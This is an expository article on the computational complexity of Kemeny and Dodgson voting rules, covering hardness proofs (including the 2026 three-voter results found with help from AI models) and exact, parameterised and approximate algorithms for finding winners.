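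The simplest version of this problem ignores the margins and asks whether reversing at most k arrows is enough to remove every cycle. Richard Karp proved in 1972 that it is NP-complete. In 1989, Bartholdi and colleagues used his result to prove that deciding whether any ranking has a total distance of at most a given number is also NP-complete. Given a directed graph, they make each point a candidate and use McGarvey's construction, with two voters for each arrow, to give every arrow a margin of 2 and leave all other pairs tied. A ranking's total distance is then a constant plus 2 for each arrow it overrides, so k arrows are enough exactly when some ranking has a total distance of at most the constant plus 2k. Bartholdi and colleagues also proved that the winner problem is NP-hard.

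Their construction needs more voters as the graph grows, but later proofs show that a handful of voters is enough for hardness.

Karp's own proof starts from a problem called vertex cover. Suppose a museum wants to post guards at its junctions so that every corridor has a guard at one end or the other, and asks whether k guards are enough. Each junction V becomes two points, V-in and V-out, with an arrow from V-in to V-out. Each corridor between V and W becomes two arrows, from V-out to W-in and from W-out to V-in. The four arrows make a cycle:

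V-in → V-out → W-in → W-out → V-in

Reversing V's own arrow, from V-in to V-out, corresponds to posting a guard at V, because it breaks every such cycle through V. Reversing a corridor arrow from V-out to W-in instead never helps more, because any cycle that uses it must also use V's own arrow, the only arrow into V-out. The smallest number of arrows to reverse therefore equals the smallest number of guards.

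A museum with a single corridor gives an election with four candidates and eight voters. The voters split 5 to 3 on the four pairs joined by arrows and 4 to 4 on the other two, so the constant is 4 × 3 + 2 × 4 = 20. The best ranking overrides one arrow, which adds 2 for a total distance of 22 and corresponds to one guard.

Zwicker (2018), in *Cycles and Intractability in a Large Class of Aggregation Rules*, traces the hardness to the cyclic part of the margins, the same part that Saari wants to remove. If that part is zero, the Kemeny ranking is the Borda order. Zwicker also varies the number of levels into which ballots and outcomes sort the candidates. The closest outcome is quick to find when either has only two levels, as ballots do in approval voting, where voters mark the candidates they find acceptable. Finding it is already NP-hard when both have three levels, for example when members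 of a hiring committee sort applicants into strong, possible and unsuitable and want a joint sorting of the same kind.

### Who tops the ranking?

The exact difficulty of the winner problem was unknown until Edith Hemaspaandra, Holger Spakowski and Jörg Vogel proved that it is Theta-2-p-complete, like the winner problems for Dodgson's and Young's rules. *Completeness for Parallel Access to NP and Counting Class Separations* (Spakowski, 2005) gives the full proof. As with Dodgson's rule, the problem is in the class because an algorithm can use simultaneous NP queries to check, for every candidate X and every k, whether some ranking with X first has a total distance of at most k.

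For hardness, the proof begins with two museums that have the same number of junctions, N, and the question of whether the first needs at most as many guards as the second. Klaus Wagner had proved that this comparison is Theta-2-p-complete. The proof turns it into a question about a single candidate in three steps:

1. Add a spare junction without corridors to each museum, and call the second museum's spare junction W. Then build a new corridor from every junction of the first museum to every junction of the second.
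2. One museum now needs a guard at every junction, because two unguarded junctions in different museums would leave the corridor between them unguarded. Filling the second museum takes N + 1 guards, including one at W, plus the minimum for the first. Filling the first takes N + 1 guards plus the minimum for the second, and W needs no guard. Some cheapest plan therefore has a guard at W exactly when the first museum's minimum is no larger than the second's.
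3. Turn the joint museum into a directed graph and then into an election, as before. The only arrow into W-out comes from W-in, so a ranking with W-out on top has to override that arrow, which corresponds to a guard at W. W-out is therefore a Kemeny winner exactly when some cheapest plan has a guard at W.

According to Faliszewski and colleagues, deciding whether a candidate is the only Kemeny winner is also Theta-2-p-complete.

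A fast way to find the winner would also give a fast way to find the whole ranking. If you remove the top candidate from a Kemeny ranking, what remains must be a Kemeny ranking of the other candidates, because otherwise the original ranking could be improved. One can therefore find a winner, delete that candidate from all the ballots, and repeat until none are left. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra use this method to show that computing Kemeny scores is no harder than finding winners, apart from a polynomial amount of extra work.

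### Is a proposed ranking the best one?

A voter who wants to check an announced ranking can quickly compute its total distance, but cannot quickly tell whether another ranking has a smaller one. Trying small changes can miss a better ranking. In the test election, A>B>C>D has a total of 29, and swapping any two neighbours increases it. If D moves up one place at a time, the total rises to 32 when D passes C and 33 when it passes B, then falls to 28 when it passes A.

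Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra (2021) proved in *Kemeny Consensus Complexity* that deciding whether a given ranking is a Kemeny ranking is coNP-complete, as Olivier Hudry had conjectured in 2013. The problem is in coNP because one better ranking is enough to show that the given ranking is not a Kemeny ranking.

The hardness proof starts from the coNP-complete problem of deciding whether a given plan for guarding a museum's junctions uses as few guards as possible. Reversing the arrows of the guarded junctions removes all the cycles, and the rest of the graph then determines a ranking, up to the order of some candidates. If some guard is plainly unnecessary, which is easy to check, the answer is no. Otherwise, the ranking is a Kemeny ranking exactly when the plan uses as few guards as possible. The proof works because each guard plan translates directly into a ranking. Most NP-hardness proofs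 are harder to adapt in this way, since the solutions of the two problems need not match one to one.

*On weakly and strongly popular rankings* (2021) proves that a Kemeny ranking can be found in polynomial time exactly when there is a polynomial-time method that, given any ranking, either finds a better one or establishes that there is none. With such a method, one could start from any ranking and keep improving it until no better one exists. Each step lowers the total by at least 1, and the total is never more than the number of voters times the number of pairs, so the process would take at most 66 steps in the test election.

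Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra point out that a group that wants the ranking X to win can do no better than to submit X on all its ballots. If a member changes a ballot from Y to X, X's total distance from the ballots falls by the distance between X and Y, and no other ranking's total can fall by more. Checking whether X has won is harder, and the group may be unable to do it. This advice is only for voters who care about the whole order, and a voter who mainly wants one candidate to win may have to work out which ranking to submit.

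## How few voters make Kemeny's rule hard?

The 1989 proof that Kemeny's rule is hard uses two voters for every arrow of a graph, so its elections have many voters as well as many candidates. In practice there may be few voters. For example, a tool that merges the results of four search engines has four voters and thousands of candidates. Two proofs from July 2026 settled the case where the number of voters is fixed and only the number of candidates grows. Kemeny's rule is then easy with one or two voters and NP-hard with three or more. Dodgson's rule is easy for any fixed number of voters.

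### One or two voters

With one voter, the ballot itself is the Kemeny ranking. With two voters, a pair they disagree on adds 1 to the total distance, whichever way a ranking orders it. A pair they agree on adds 0 if the ranking matches them and 2 if it doesn't. The Kemeny rankings are therefore exactly those that order every agreed pair as the voters do, including both ballots.

For example, if the ballots are A>B>C>D and B>A>D>C, both voters put A and B above C and D. Four rankings also put A and B above C and D, and each has a total distance of 2 from the ballots. A candidate wins exactly when no rival is above it on both ballots, which is quick to check.

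### Four voters and every larger even number

A small group of voters cannot produce every majority graph. Richard Stearns, Paul Erdős and Leo Moser showed by 1964 that the number of voters needed to do so grows in proportion to m/log m for m candidates. A hardness proof for four voters therefore has to use graphs that four ballots can produce and on which Kemeny's rule is still hard.

Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues gave such a proof in 2001 while studying how to combine web search results. Therese Biedl, Franz Brandenburg and Xiaotie Deng corrected a small error in it in 2009. *k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting* (Bachmeier, Brandt and colleagues, 2017) gives a short version. It starts from the problem of finding the fewest arrows one must reverse to remove all cycles from any directed graph. It then splits every arrow in two by putting a new candidate in the middle. Any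 cycle that used the old arrow now uses both halves, so reversing one half breaks the same cycles, and the smallest number of reversals stays the same.

Four ballots can produce any graph of this kind. Take the cycle of A, B and C, with P halfway from A to B, Q halfway from B to C and R halfway from C to A:

| Voter | Ballot |
|---|---|
| 1 | A>P>B>Q>C>R |
| 2 | C>R>B>Q>A>P |
| 3 | R>A>P>B>Q>C |
| 4 | Q>C>P>B>R>A |

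Voters 1 and 2 agree only that each original candidate is above the midpoint of its outgoing arrow. Voters 3 and 4 agree only that each midpoint is above the candidate its arrow leads to. Each half-arrow therefore has a majority of 3 to 1, and the other nine pairs tie. In larger graphs, where a candidate can have several outgoing arrows, voters 1 and 2 both list the midpoints directly below the candidate but in opposite orders, so the midpoints tie with each other. Voters 3 and 4 treat incoming arrows in the same way.

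The result extends to six, eight and every larger even number of voters. Adding two opposite ballots, such as A>B>C and C>B>A, changes no margin, so the Kemeny rankings stay the same.

### Why odd numbers resisted

The four-voter construction depends on ties, because a ranking can put tied candidates in either order without changing its Kemeny score. With an odd number of voters, no pair ties, so the majority graph is a tournament. The pairs that the construction would leave tied now have arrows too, and these can form cycles of their own.

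Researchers therefore first had to show that finding the smallest feedback arc set is hard even in a tournament. Jørgen Bang-Jensen and Carsten Thomassen posed this problem in 1992, and Noga Alon solved it in 2006 by removing the random choices from an earlier randomised proof. Shortly afterwards, Vincent Conitzer found a direct construction. He started from the problem of satisfying as many clauses of a logical formula as possible, and represented each variable by six blocks of candidates and each clause by one more candidate.

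These proofs showed that Kemeny's rule is hard for odd electorates, but the number of voters still grew with the puzzle. Bachmeier and colleagues, whose journal paper appeared in 2019, reduced the number of voters to seven. Their method divides the arrows of a tournament into several sets. For each set, a pair of voters agrees on its arrows and disagrees about everything else. If the remaining arrows contain no cycle, one more voter can rank the candidates in line with all of them. Three pairs and one extra voter are enough for a slight variant of Conitzer's tournaments, and adding pairs of voters with opposite ballots extends the result to nine, eleven and so on. Using similar methods, Bachmeier and colleagues found that ranked pairs and the other hard rules they studied remain hard with at most eleven voters.

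The cases of three and five voters remained open. Three voters can produce every tournament with up to seven candidates, but they cannot produce 96 of the 6,880 tournaments with eight. Peters points out that three voters also cannot produce some of Conitzer's tournaments, even when the logic puzzle has only four clauses. A proof for three voters therefore needed new tournaments.

### From dividing a class to three ballots

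Peters's proof starts from the maximum cut problem, which has been known to be NP-complete since 1976. Suppose a school has to divide its pupils between two classrooms, and some pairs of pupils quarrel. The problem is to decide whether some division separates at least k quarrelling pairs.

Peters numbers the pupils from 1 to N and assumes that the numbers of any two who quarrel differ by an even number of at least 6. This assumption does not make the problem easier, because we can multiply every pupil's number by 6 and fill the gaps with pupils who never quarrel.

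Each pupil becomes six blocks of candidates, A to F. A block contains K candidates, where K is very large, and every ballot keeps them together. Voters 1 and 2 rank the members of a block in the same order and voter 3 reverses it, so every majority within a block is 2 to 1. The three voters rank one pupil's blocks as follows:

| Voter | Order of the blocks | Majorities that outvote this voter |
|---|---|---|
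| 1 | A>E>F>B>C>D | D over A, B over F, C over E, D over E, D over F |
| 2 | B>D>F>A>C>E | A over B, A over F, E over B, C over D, E over F |
| 3 | C>D>E>A>B>F | A over C, A over E, B over C, B over D, F over C |

Each of the 15 pairs appears once in the last column, so every majority is 2 to 1. The candidate earlier in the alphabet wins each pair, except that D beats A, E beats B and F beats C.

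Only two rankings of the six blocks override as few as three majorities. The tournament contains three cycles that share no arrow:

D → A → B → D,  E → B → C → E,  F → C → D → F

Every ranking has to break each of them, so it overrides at least three majorities. Three more cycles also share no arrow with one another:

D → A → C → D,  E → B → D → E,  F → C → E → F

A ranking that overrides only three majorities must break all six cycles with three arrows, so each of these arrows has to belong to one cycle on each line. Exactly six arrows do, and they link the six cycles into a ring in which each arrow connects two neighbours. Three arrows can reach all six cycles only if one takes every other arrow around the ring, which leaves two possibilities:

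- Overriding D over A, E over B and F over C gives the order ABCDEF.
- Overriding B over D, C over D and C over E gives the order DAEBFC.

ABCDEF stands for the left classroom and DAEBFC for the right one.

To combine the pupils, voters 1 and 3 list them from 1 to N and voter 2 lists them from N to 1, so every block of a lower-numbered pupil beats every block of a higher-numbered one. Overriding a majority between two blocks adds K² to the Kemeny score, since it affects K × K pairs of candidates. K is so large that overriding even one majority beyond the unavoidable three per pupil would add more to the score than all other choices in the ranking could save. A Kemeny ranking therefore lists the pupils in order and gives each of them one of the two best orders, and these choices divide the class.

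### How a quarrel affects the cost

Each quarrel adds two candidates, ℓ and r. Suppose pupils i and j quarrel, with i below j. Voter 1 puts ℓ and r among pupil i's blocks, in the order A>ℓ>E>F>B>r>C>D. Voter 3 puts them among pupil j's blocks, in the order C>D>r>E>A>B>ℓ>F. Voter 2 puts both among the blocks of the pupil halfway between i and j.

Voter 2 therefore ranks ℓ above all of pupil i's blocks and voter 3 ranks it below them, so voter 1 decides these contests. A beats ℓ, and ℓ beats the other five blocks. If pupil i is in the left classroom, ℓ fits between A and B without overriding any majority. If pupil i is in the right classroom, the order is DAEBFC. Because D comes before A, ℓ must be on the wrong side of at least one of them, which adds K to the Kemeny score.

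At pupil j, voters 1 and 2 cancel, so voter 3 decides. Since ℓ beats only F, it again adds no penalty in the left order, where it sits between E and F, and adds a penalty of K in the right order. By a similar count, r adds a penalty of K next to a pupil in the right classroom and 2K next to one in the left.

A ranking can place ℓ and r next to either pupil i or pupil j. Voter 2 places them halfway between i and j, so they beat the pupils between i and the halfway point and lose to those between the halfway point and j. For each of the two candidates, the ranking therefore has the same number of disagreements with the voters over the other pupils whether the candidate is next to i or next to j, and a Kemeny ranking uses the place with fewer disagreements overall.

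| Classrooms of the two pupils | Cost of ℓ | Cost of r | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both left | 0 | 2K | 2K |
| One in each | 0 | K | K |
| Both right | K | K | 2K |

Separating a quarrelling pair therefore lowers the Kemeny score by exactly K. The rest of the score comes only from contests among the ℓ and r candidates. Even overriding all of those majorities would add less than K, which is too little to offset separating one more pair. The lowest possible Kemeny score thus determines how many quarrelling pairs the school can separate.

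The smallest example has seven pupils, of whom only pupils 1 and 7 quarrel. The blocks always add 21K² to the score. The quarrel adds 38K if the two pupils are apart and 39K if they are together, and the contest between ℓ and r adds at most 1. Peters sets K to 1000(N + 1)⁴, which is about 4 million here, so the election has 172 million candidates. The number of candidates grows roughly with the fifth power of the number of pupils, so the translation takes polynomial time, but the elections it produces are far larger than real ones.

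Adding pairs of opposite ballots extends the hardness result from three voters to every larger odd number. Together with the result for even numbers, this makes Kemeny's rule hard for every fixed number of voters from three upward.

### How Peters and two AI models found the proof

Peters had asked language models for some time to prove hardness for five voters, with little success. In July 2026 he gave the problem to GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, a mode of OpenAI's model that uses many subagents. He included the papers by Conitzer and by Bachmeier and colleagues, and told it not to try to produce Conitzer's tournaments with five voters, as earlier models had tried to do. The model ran on its own for about 6 hours and 45 minutes and found a correct reduction for five voters. The reduction was complicated, using 26 candidates for each vertex of the graph plus "wall" candidates to keep the ranking in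 order.

Peters then had GPT 5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 simplify the reduction over many rounds. Claude Fable 5 also tried to get the number of voters down to three but made little progress. Peters gave its notes and scripts, along with the five-voter reduction, to GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, which obtained the three-voter result after roughly four hours.

Peters says his main mathematical contribution was the simplification that followed. For example, he suggested the condition on the numbers of quarrelling pupils, which allows a smaller set of blocks and leaves fewer cases to check. A SAT solver helped design the six-block tournament. Peters wrote the paper himself because he finds current models very bad at explaining their reasoning to people. He and Claude models also formalised the correctness of the reduction in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

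### An independent proof that also covers winners

Péter Madarasi, a mathematician in Budapest, had almost finished a proof of the same result when Peters's paper appeared at the end of July. He used ChatGPT to search the literature, edit the text and check proofs informally. Madarasi also starts from maximum cut and gives each vertex six blocks with exactly two best orders, but he uses graphs in which every vertex has four edges. In terms of the school, every pupil has exactly four quarrels, so

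separated pairs = 4 × (pupils on the right) − 2 × (quarrels within the right classroom).

Madarasi builds an election in which moving a pupil to the right classroom lowers the Kemeny score by 2K and each quarrel within that classroom raises it by K. The net reduction is then K/2 for each quarrelling pair split between the classrooms, apart from small terms that cannot change the answer. This construction needs only one extra candidate per quarrel, and K can be much smaller. Five pupils who all quarrel with one another give an election with 61,460 candidates.

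Both proofs show that it is NP-complete to decide whether any ranking has at most a given total distance. Michael Lampis proved in 2022 that the winner problem is Theta-2-p-complete with seven voters, and Peters thought that Lampis's ideas would probably carry over to three. Madarasi then proved that the problem is Theta-2-p-complete with three voters. He compares two schools and builds an election in which a certain candidate wins exactly when the first school's largest group of pupils without any quarrels is larger than the second's.

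Deciding whether a candidate is the only winner is equally hard with three voters, as is deciding whether X is above Y in some or in every Kemeny ranking. Checking whether a given ranking is a Kemeny ranking also remains coNP-complete. Three voters are therefore enough to make Kemeny's rule as hard as it is in general, if there are enough candidates.

### The two-thirds threshold

If, for every pair of candidates, more than two thirds of the voters agree on which is better, the majority graph has no cycles, as shown earlier, and the ranking that follows every majority is the only Kemeny ranking. Madarasi proved that finding a Kemeny ranking is as hard as in general if the share who agree on each pair is only guaranteed to be at least two thirds, or any smaller share down to one half.

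In his three-voter elections, every majority is exactly two thirds. To get smaller majorities, he copies the three ballots and adds pairs of opposite ballots. For n voters who split s to n − s on every pair of candidates, he takes 2s − n copies of each ballot and adds 2n − 3s opposite pairs. With ten voters and a 6–4 split, for example, two copies of each ballot and two opposite pairs make 6 + 4 = 10 ballots. The Kemeny rankings are the same as for the original three voters.

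The threshold has an odd consequence when no pair of candidates ties:

| Voters | Narrowest possible win | Share | Kemeny's rule without ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2–1 | 66.7% | Hard |
| 4 | 3–1 | 75% | Easy |
| 5 | 3–2 | 60% | Hard |
| 6 | 4–2 | 66.7% | Hard |
| 7 | 4–3 | 57.1% | Hard |

Four is the only number of voters above two for which ruling out ties makes the problem easy. Every pairwise win then has at least three of the four votes, and majorities above two thirds cannot form a cycle. With more voters, the narrowest possible win is at most two thirds. The hardness proof for four voters therefore had to include ties.

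### Other problems that are now hard with fewer voters

Several earlier hardness proofs started from Kemeny's rule with four voters. Peters notes that many of them can now start from three, which also lowers the number of voters in their results.

| Problem | Hard with (before) | Hard with (now) |
|---|---|---|
| Find the ranking with the smallest sum of squared distances | 4 voters | 3 voters |
| Find the ranking whose largest distance to any ballot is smallest | 4 voters | 3 voters |
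| Decide whether a given number of swaps can make all ballots single-peaked | 8 voters | 6 voters |

Madarasi independently proved the three-voter results for squared distances and for the largest distance. Both problems remain hard even if the three ballots are equally far from one another.

The new bound also affects popular rankings. A ranking is popular if no majority of voters would prefer a different one, where each voter prefers the ranking closer to their own ballot. Peters concludes that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can decide whether a popular ranking exists, even with four or five voters. Measuring how similar two elections are after renaming their voters and candidates is also hard with three voters in each.

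In Madarasi's elections, all margins equal 1. Slater's rule ignores the size of majorities, so it chooses the same rankings as Kemeny's rule in these elections. The winner problem for Slater's rule is therefore also Theta-2-p-complete with three voters, whereas Lampis's proof had needed seven. It is also NP-hard to find the most likely true order from three judges' rankings under the model of voters' mistakes described earlier.

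The result also answers a question that Biedl, Brandenburg and Deng called "wide open" in 2009. They were studying drawings in which straight lines connect the points of one row to the points of another, one line per point. The number of crossings is the Kendall tau distance between the orders of the two rows. If three such drawings must share the order of one row, choosing that order to minimise the total crossings is the same problem as finding a Kemeny ranking for three voters, so it is also NP-hard.

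## How are Dodgson and Kemeny winners found in practice?

The hardness proofs for Dodgson's and Kemeny's rules concern the worst election of each size, but election organizers only need to find the winner of their own election. They can run an exact algorithm and see whether it finishes, use an algorithm that is fast when some quantity in the election is small, accept an answer that is provably close to the best one, or use a heuristic that usually works and indicates when it may have failed.

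The first step should always be to check for a Condorcet winner, which takes fewer than 2m pairwise contests among m candidates. If there is one, both rules elect that candidate. An election needs harder methods only if it has no Condorcet winner or the group wants Kemeny's full ranking.

### Exact answers from a general-purpose solver

Dodgson scores can be found by solving the integer programme described earlier. *On the approximability of Dodgson and Young elections* (Caragiannis, Covey and colleagues, 2012) uses one 0–1 variable for each number of places the candidate could move up on each ballot. With 100 candidates and 100 voters, the programme has up to 9,900 variables but 199 conditions, one for each ballot and one for each rival.

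Commercial solvers first drop the whole-number requirement, which leaves a problem that is quick to solve and gives a lower bound on the true score. If a variable comes out fractional, such as 0.4, the solver splits the problem into two cases, with the variable set to 0 in one and 1 in the other. It abandons any case whose lower bound is no lower than the score of a solution it already has. The number of cases can double with every split, so the running time is exponential in the worst case, but a few splits are often enough.

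In *Drawing a Map of Elections* (2025), Szufa, Boehmer and colleagues timed this method on 480 artificial elections, each with 100 candidates and 100 voters, drawn from 18 kinds of random model. For 16 of the 18 models, the average time was between 213 and 281 seconds. Elections from the "urn" model, in which later voters tend to copy earlier ballots, took 30 seconds on average. The slowest, averaging 513 seconds, were elections in which every voter ranks the same candidate either first or last, then ranks the same second candidate first or last among the rest, and so on.

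These times reflect the solver more than the difficulty of finding a winner. Of the 480 elections, 264 have a Condorcet winner, including almost all elections of the slowest kind. For these 264, the knockout and check described earlier would find the Dodgson winner with fewer than 20,000 rank comparisons, which takes a fraction of a second.

Kemeny's rule has an integer programme of its own. For every two candidates X and Y, the variable c(X,Y) is 1 if the ranking puts X above Y and 0 otherwise. The programme minimises the number of votes that the ranking overrides, under two conditions:

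- c(X,Y) + c(Y,X) = 1 for every pair, so one of the two is above the other.
- c(X,Y) + c(Y,Z) + c(Z,X) ≥ 1 for every three candidates in either direction, so the ranking cannot put Y above X, X above Z and Z above Y.

Forbidding cycles of three also rules out longer ones, as shown earlier for majorities. The difficulty is the number of conditions. An election with 100 candidates has 4,950 pairs but needs 323,400 conditions on triples, and one with 500 candidates needs more than 41 million.

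### Splitting the problem before solving it

If every candidate in one group beats every candidate outside it, every Kemeny ranking lists the whole group first, as with the top cycle. The same argument applies to the remaining candidates, so one can often split the field into several blocks, rank each block separately and join the results. If 100 candidates split into ten blocks of ten, the solver handles 1,200 triples instead of 161,700.

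When the field doesn't split, it may still be possible to settle the order of individual pairs. Phung and Hamel (2025), in *Efficient space reduction techniques by optimized majority rules for the Kemeny aggregation problem*, give a test for whether X is above Y in every Kemeny ranking. In a ranking that has Y above X, with other candidates between them, one could move X up to just above Y or move Y down to just below X. If one of these moves lowers the total distance whichever candidates are in between, no Kemeny ranking has Y above X.

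In the eleven-voter test election, D beats A by 5. If A were above D, moving D up past A would remove 5 disagreements with the voters and add at most 4, since D loses to B by 1 and to C by 3. Every Kemeny ranking therefore has D above A. Proving that B is above C requires both kinds of move. If C were above B with only D between them, moving B up would remove a net 4 disagreements, while moving C down would remove none. If A were between them, with or without D, moving C down would remove a net 3 or more. Together, these results leave 6 of the 24 possible rankings.

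Trying every set of candidates that could be in between would take exponential time, so Phung and Hamel use a slightly stricter condition that is quick to check. They compare X's margin over Y with a weighted mix of the disagreement with voters that the two moves might add. Each settled pair reduces the number of candidates that could be between two others, so the method repeats the test until it settles no new pairs. It then splits the field again, treating the settled pairs as if they were majorities.

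Phung and Hamel tested the method on 2,400 elections generated from the model of voters' mistakes described earlier, in which each voter judges a pair correctly with probability p. The elections had 100 candidates, 5 to 20 voters, and p between 0.505 and 0.571. A laptop solved all but four within five minutes, and those four had five voters and the lowest p. At p = 0.526 and p = 0.541, settling pairs first made the solver 200 to 1,000 times faster on average than splitting into blocks alone. At p = 0.505, where the ballots are almost random, the speedup was at most about sixfold.

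For elections with 500 candidates and 10 voters, they measured only how far the preprocessing shrinks the problem:

| Chance p of judging a pair correctly | Pairs settled | Largest block, plain splitting | Largest block, after settling pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.556 | 99.7% | 58 | 17 |
| 0.541 | 99.6% | 206 | 30 |
| 0.526 | 98.9% | 484 | 100 |
| 0.513 | 95.0% | 500 | 496 |

In the last row, 95% of the pairs are settled, but the other 5% still connect nearly all the candidates into one group, so the solver would be left with almost the original problem.

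Real rankings are usually more orderly. Phung and Hamel ran the method on all the complete rankings without ties in the PrefLib library, and its solving time exceeded five minutes on only four elections, each of which had a block of more than 200 candidates after plain splitting. In *Kemeny median rankings with ties under constraints on the buckets*, Romano, Coraggio and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude from the literature that exact methods still need a lot of computation for a few hundred options, especially when the judges disagree.

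### When one number stays small

Some algorithms for finding Dodgson and Kemeny winners run in time f(k) times a fixed power of the input size, where k is some measure of the election and f may grow very fast but depends only on k. Such an algorithm is practical when k is small, even if the election is large in other respects.

Dodgson winners can be found in polynomial time when the number of candidates is fixed. Four candidates can be ranked in only 24 ways, so an integer programme that groups identical ballots has the same number of variables for a hundred voters as for a hundred million. Hendrik Lenstra proved in 1983 that integer programmes with a fixed number of variables can be solved in polynomial time.

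Having few voters helps less. With n ballots and at most m possible moves on each, there are at most mⁿ combinations to try. Three voters and 100 candidates give up to a million combinations, and each additional voter multiplies that limit by 100. In 2010, Michael Fellows and colleagues gave strong evidence that the exponent of m must depend on the number of voters.

The score itself can also serve as k. Caragiannis and colleagues cite an algorithm by Nadja Betzler and colleagues that decides whether a candidate's score is at most k in about 2ᵏ·nk + nm steps. One can reach this bound by going through the ballots one at a time and keeping a table of the fewest swaps needed to gain each combination of votes. In the test election, C needs two votes against A and two against B, so the table has 3 × 3 = 9 entries, for 0, 1 or 2 votes gained against each. A rival against whom the candidate needs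 d votes multiplies the size of the table by d + 1, which is at most 2ᵈ. Each swap gains at most one vote, so if the score is at most k, the needed votes add up to at most k and the table has at most 2ᵏ entries.

With a score k of 20 and 100 voters, this takes about two billion steps, which a computer can do in seconds. But in a town election, the candidates may need hundreds of votes, which makes 2ᵏ far too large, so it is better to let k be the number of candidates. For Young's rule, Caragiannis and colleagues report that an algorithm of this kind is unlikely to exist if k is the number of voters who stay.

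A small number of voters doesn't help with Kemeny's rule, which Peters and Madarasi proved in 2026 to be NP-hard even with three voters. A small number of candidates does help. The obvious method tries all m! rankings. A better one finds the best order for every group of candidates, starting with the smallest groups. To order a group, it tries each member in last place and looks up the best order of the others, which it has already found. In the test election, the last step is:

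| Last place | Best order of the other three | Margins it overrides | Margins overridden by the last place | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B>C>D | 0 | A over B, A over C (6) | 6 |
| B | D>A>C | 3 | B over C, B over D (4) | 7 |
| C | D>A>B | 1 | C over D (3) | 4 |
| D | A>B>C | 0 | D over A (5) | 5 |

The Kemeny ranking is D>A>B>C, which has the smallest total, 4. With m candidates there are 2ᵐ groups, so the work grows roughly as 2ᵐ times m². For 20 candidates, that is about 400 million steps, compared with 2.4 quintillion possible rankings. For 40 candidates, the table would need more than a trillion entries, so memory usually becomes the limit before running time does.

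Kemeny rankings are also easier to find when the ballots are similar. Let d be the average Kendall tau distance between two ballots. The Kemeny ranking is on average at most d from the ballots, because its total distance from them is no larger than any ballot's. If a candidate is j places lower in one ranking than in another, the two rankings are at least j apart. A candidate's place in the Kemeny ranking is therefore within d of its average place on the ballots. This leaves about 4d possible candidates for each place, and an algorithm only has to keep track of subsets of those. Betzler and colleagues used this to find a Kemeny ranking in about 16ᵈ times a polynomial number of steps.

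For d = 5, the factor 16ᵈ is about a million, even with thousands of candidates. But such close agreement is rare. Two random rankings of 100 candidates are 2,475 apart on average.

### Kemeny rankings that are nearly the best

The simplest way to approximate a Kemeny ranking is to pick a ballot at random. On average, its total distance from all the ballots is less than twice the smallest possible. To prove this, let K be a Kemeny ranking with total distance T, and let n be the number of voters. The distance between two ballots is at most the distance from the first ballot to K plus the distance from K to the second. When this inequality is added up over all ordered pairs of different voters, each ballot's distance to K appears 2(n − 1) times. The ballots' total distances therefore add up to at most 2(n − 1)T, and their average is at most 2T(n − 1)/n. For three voters, this bound is 4/3 of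 the smallest possible total.

In the test election, the average ballot has a total distance of 30.2, compared with 28 for the Kemeny ranking. But choosing a ballot is not a Condorcet-consistent rule, even if one picks the best ballot instead of a random one, because every voter can rank the Condorcet winner second, and then no ballot has that candidate on top. Splitting the candidates into blocks first and choosing a ballot separately for each block fixes this. A Condorcet winner then forms a block alone at the top, and the factor of 2 still holds because the order between blocks is already optimal.

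Pivot sorting, which Nir Ailon, Moses Charikar and Alantha Newman proposed for this problem, uses the majorities instead of a ballot. It picks a random candidate as the pivot, puts everyone who beats the pivot above it and everyone else below, and then does the same within each part. In the test election:

- Pivot A gives D>A>B>C, with a total distance of 28.
- Pivot B or C gives A>B>C>D, with 29.
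- Pivot D gives B>C>D>A, with 30.

Pivot sorting is Condorcet-consistent for any choice of pivots, because a Condorcet winner beats every pivot and always ends up in the top part.

Choosing a random ballot and pivot sorting do badly on different elections. If 90% of voters agree on how to order a pair of candidates, a random ballot ranks the pair the other way one time in ten, and its expected number of disagreements with voters on that pair is 1.8 times the minimum. If the voters split evenly, it produces no more than the minimum. Pivot sorting overrides a majority only when the pair forms a cycle with the pivot, and cycles require some fairly narrow majorities. Ailon and his colleagues proved that the better of the two results has an expected total of at most 11/7 of the minimum, or about 1.57 times.

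In 2007, Claire Kenyon-Mathieu and Warren Schudy showed that for any chosen error, such as 1%, a polynomial-time algorithm can find a ranking that overrides at most that much more of the vote than the best ranking does. The method relies on every pair of candidates having votes to compare. If even the best ranking overrides many votes, an error that is small compared with the number of pairs is also small compared with the total number of overridden votes. If the best ranking overrides few votes, the rough position of most candidates is easy to find, and the hard choices are confined to small stretches of the ranking. The running time grows so steeply as the permitted error shrinks that the result is mainly theoretical.

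A lower bound on the total distance can also show how close a ranking is to the best one, even when the best one is unknown. Every ranking must disagree with at least the minority of voters on each pair, so the sum of the minority votes over all pairs is such a bound. In the test election, the bound is 24, so someone who had found only A>B>C>D, with a total of 29, would know that its total was within 21% of the best. Romano and colleagues use a bound of this kind to judge their own method.

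### Very large rankings with some pairs fixed

*Robust large-scale approximate solutions of the constrained Kemeny aggregation ranking problem* (Phung and Hamel, 2026) deals with rankings in which the order of certain pairs is fixed in advance. In its example, a laboratory has ranked genes or proteins in many noisy experiments, and biologists later learn that one step in a pathway must come before another. Repeating the experiments would be expensive, so the laboratory wants the ranking that best fits the existing data while keeping that step before the other.

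The fastest of these methods extends Copeland's rule. Each candidate gets a point for every rival that the fixed pairs place below it, and for every rival it beats unless the fixed pairs place that rival above it. Ranking m candidates by points takes about m² steps once the pairwise margins are known. The resulting ranking's total distance from the votes is at most four times that of the best ranking that respects the fixed pairs. If at least one Kemeny ranking found without the fixed pairs respects them, the method always puts the Condorcet winner first, if there is one.

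The resulting ranking may violate the fixed pairs. Suppose D must be above A in the test election. D gets a point for beating A, but A still gets two points for beating B and C, so the method ranks A above D.

A slower version avoids this by solving the Kemeny programme without the whole-number requirement, with the variables for the fixed pairs set to 1. It then ranks each candidate X by the sum of c(X,Y) over all rivals Y. If X must be above Y, the conditions on triples ensure that X's variable against any third candidate is at least as large as Y's. X also has a 1 against Y, so X's sum is larger. This version is also within a factor of 4, and running it separately on each block makes it respect majorities between blocks. In the test election, it gives D>A>B>C, the Kemeny ranking.

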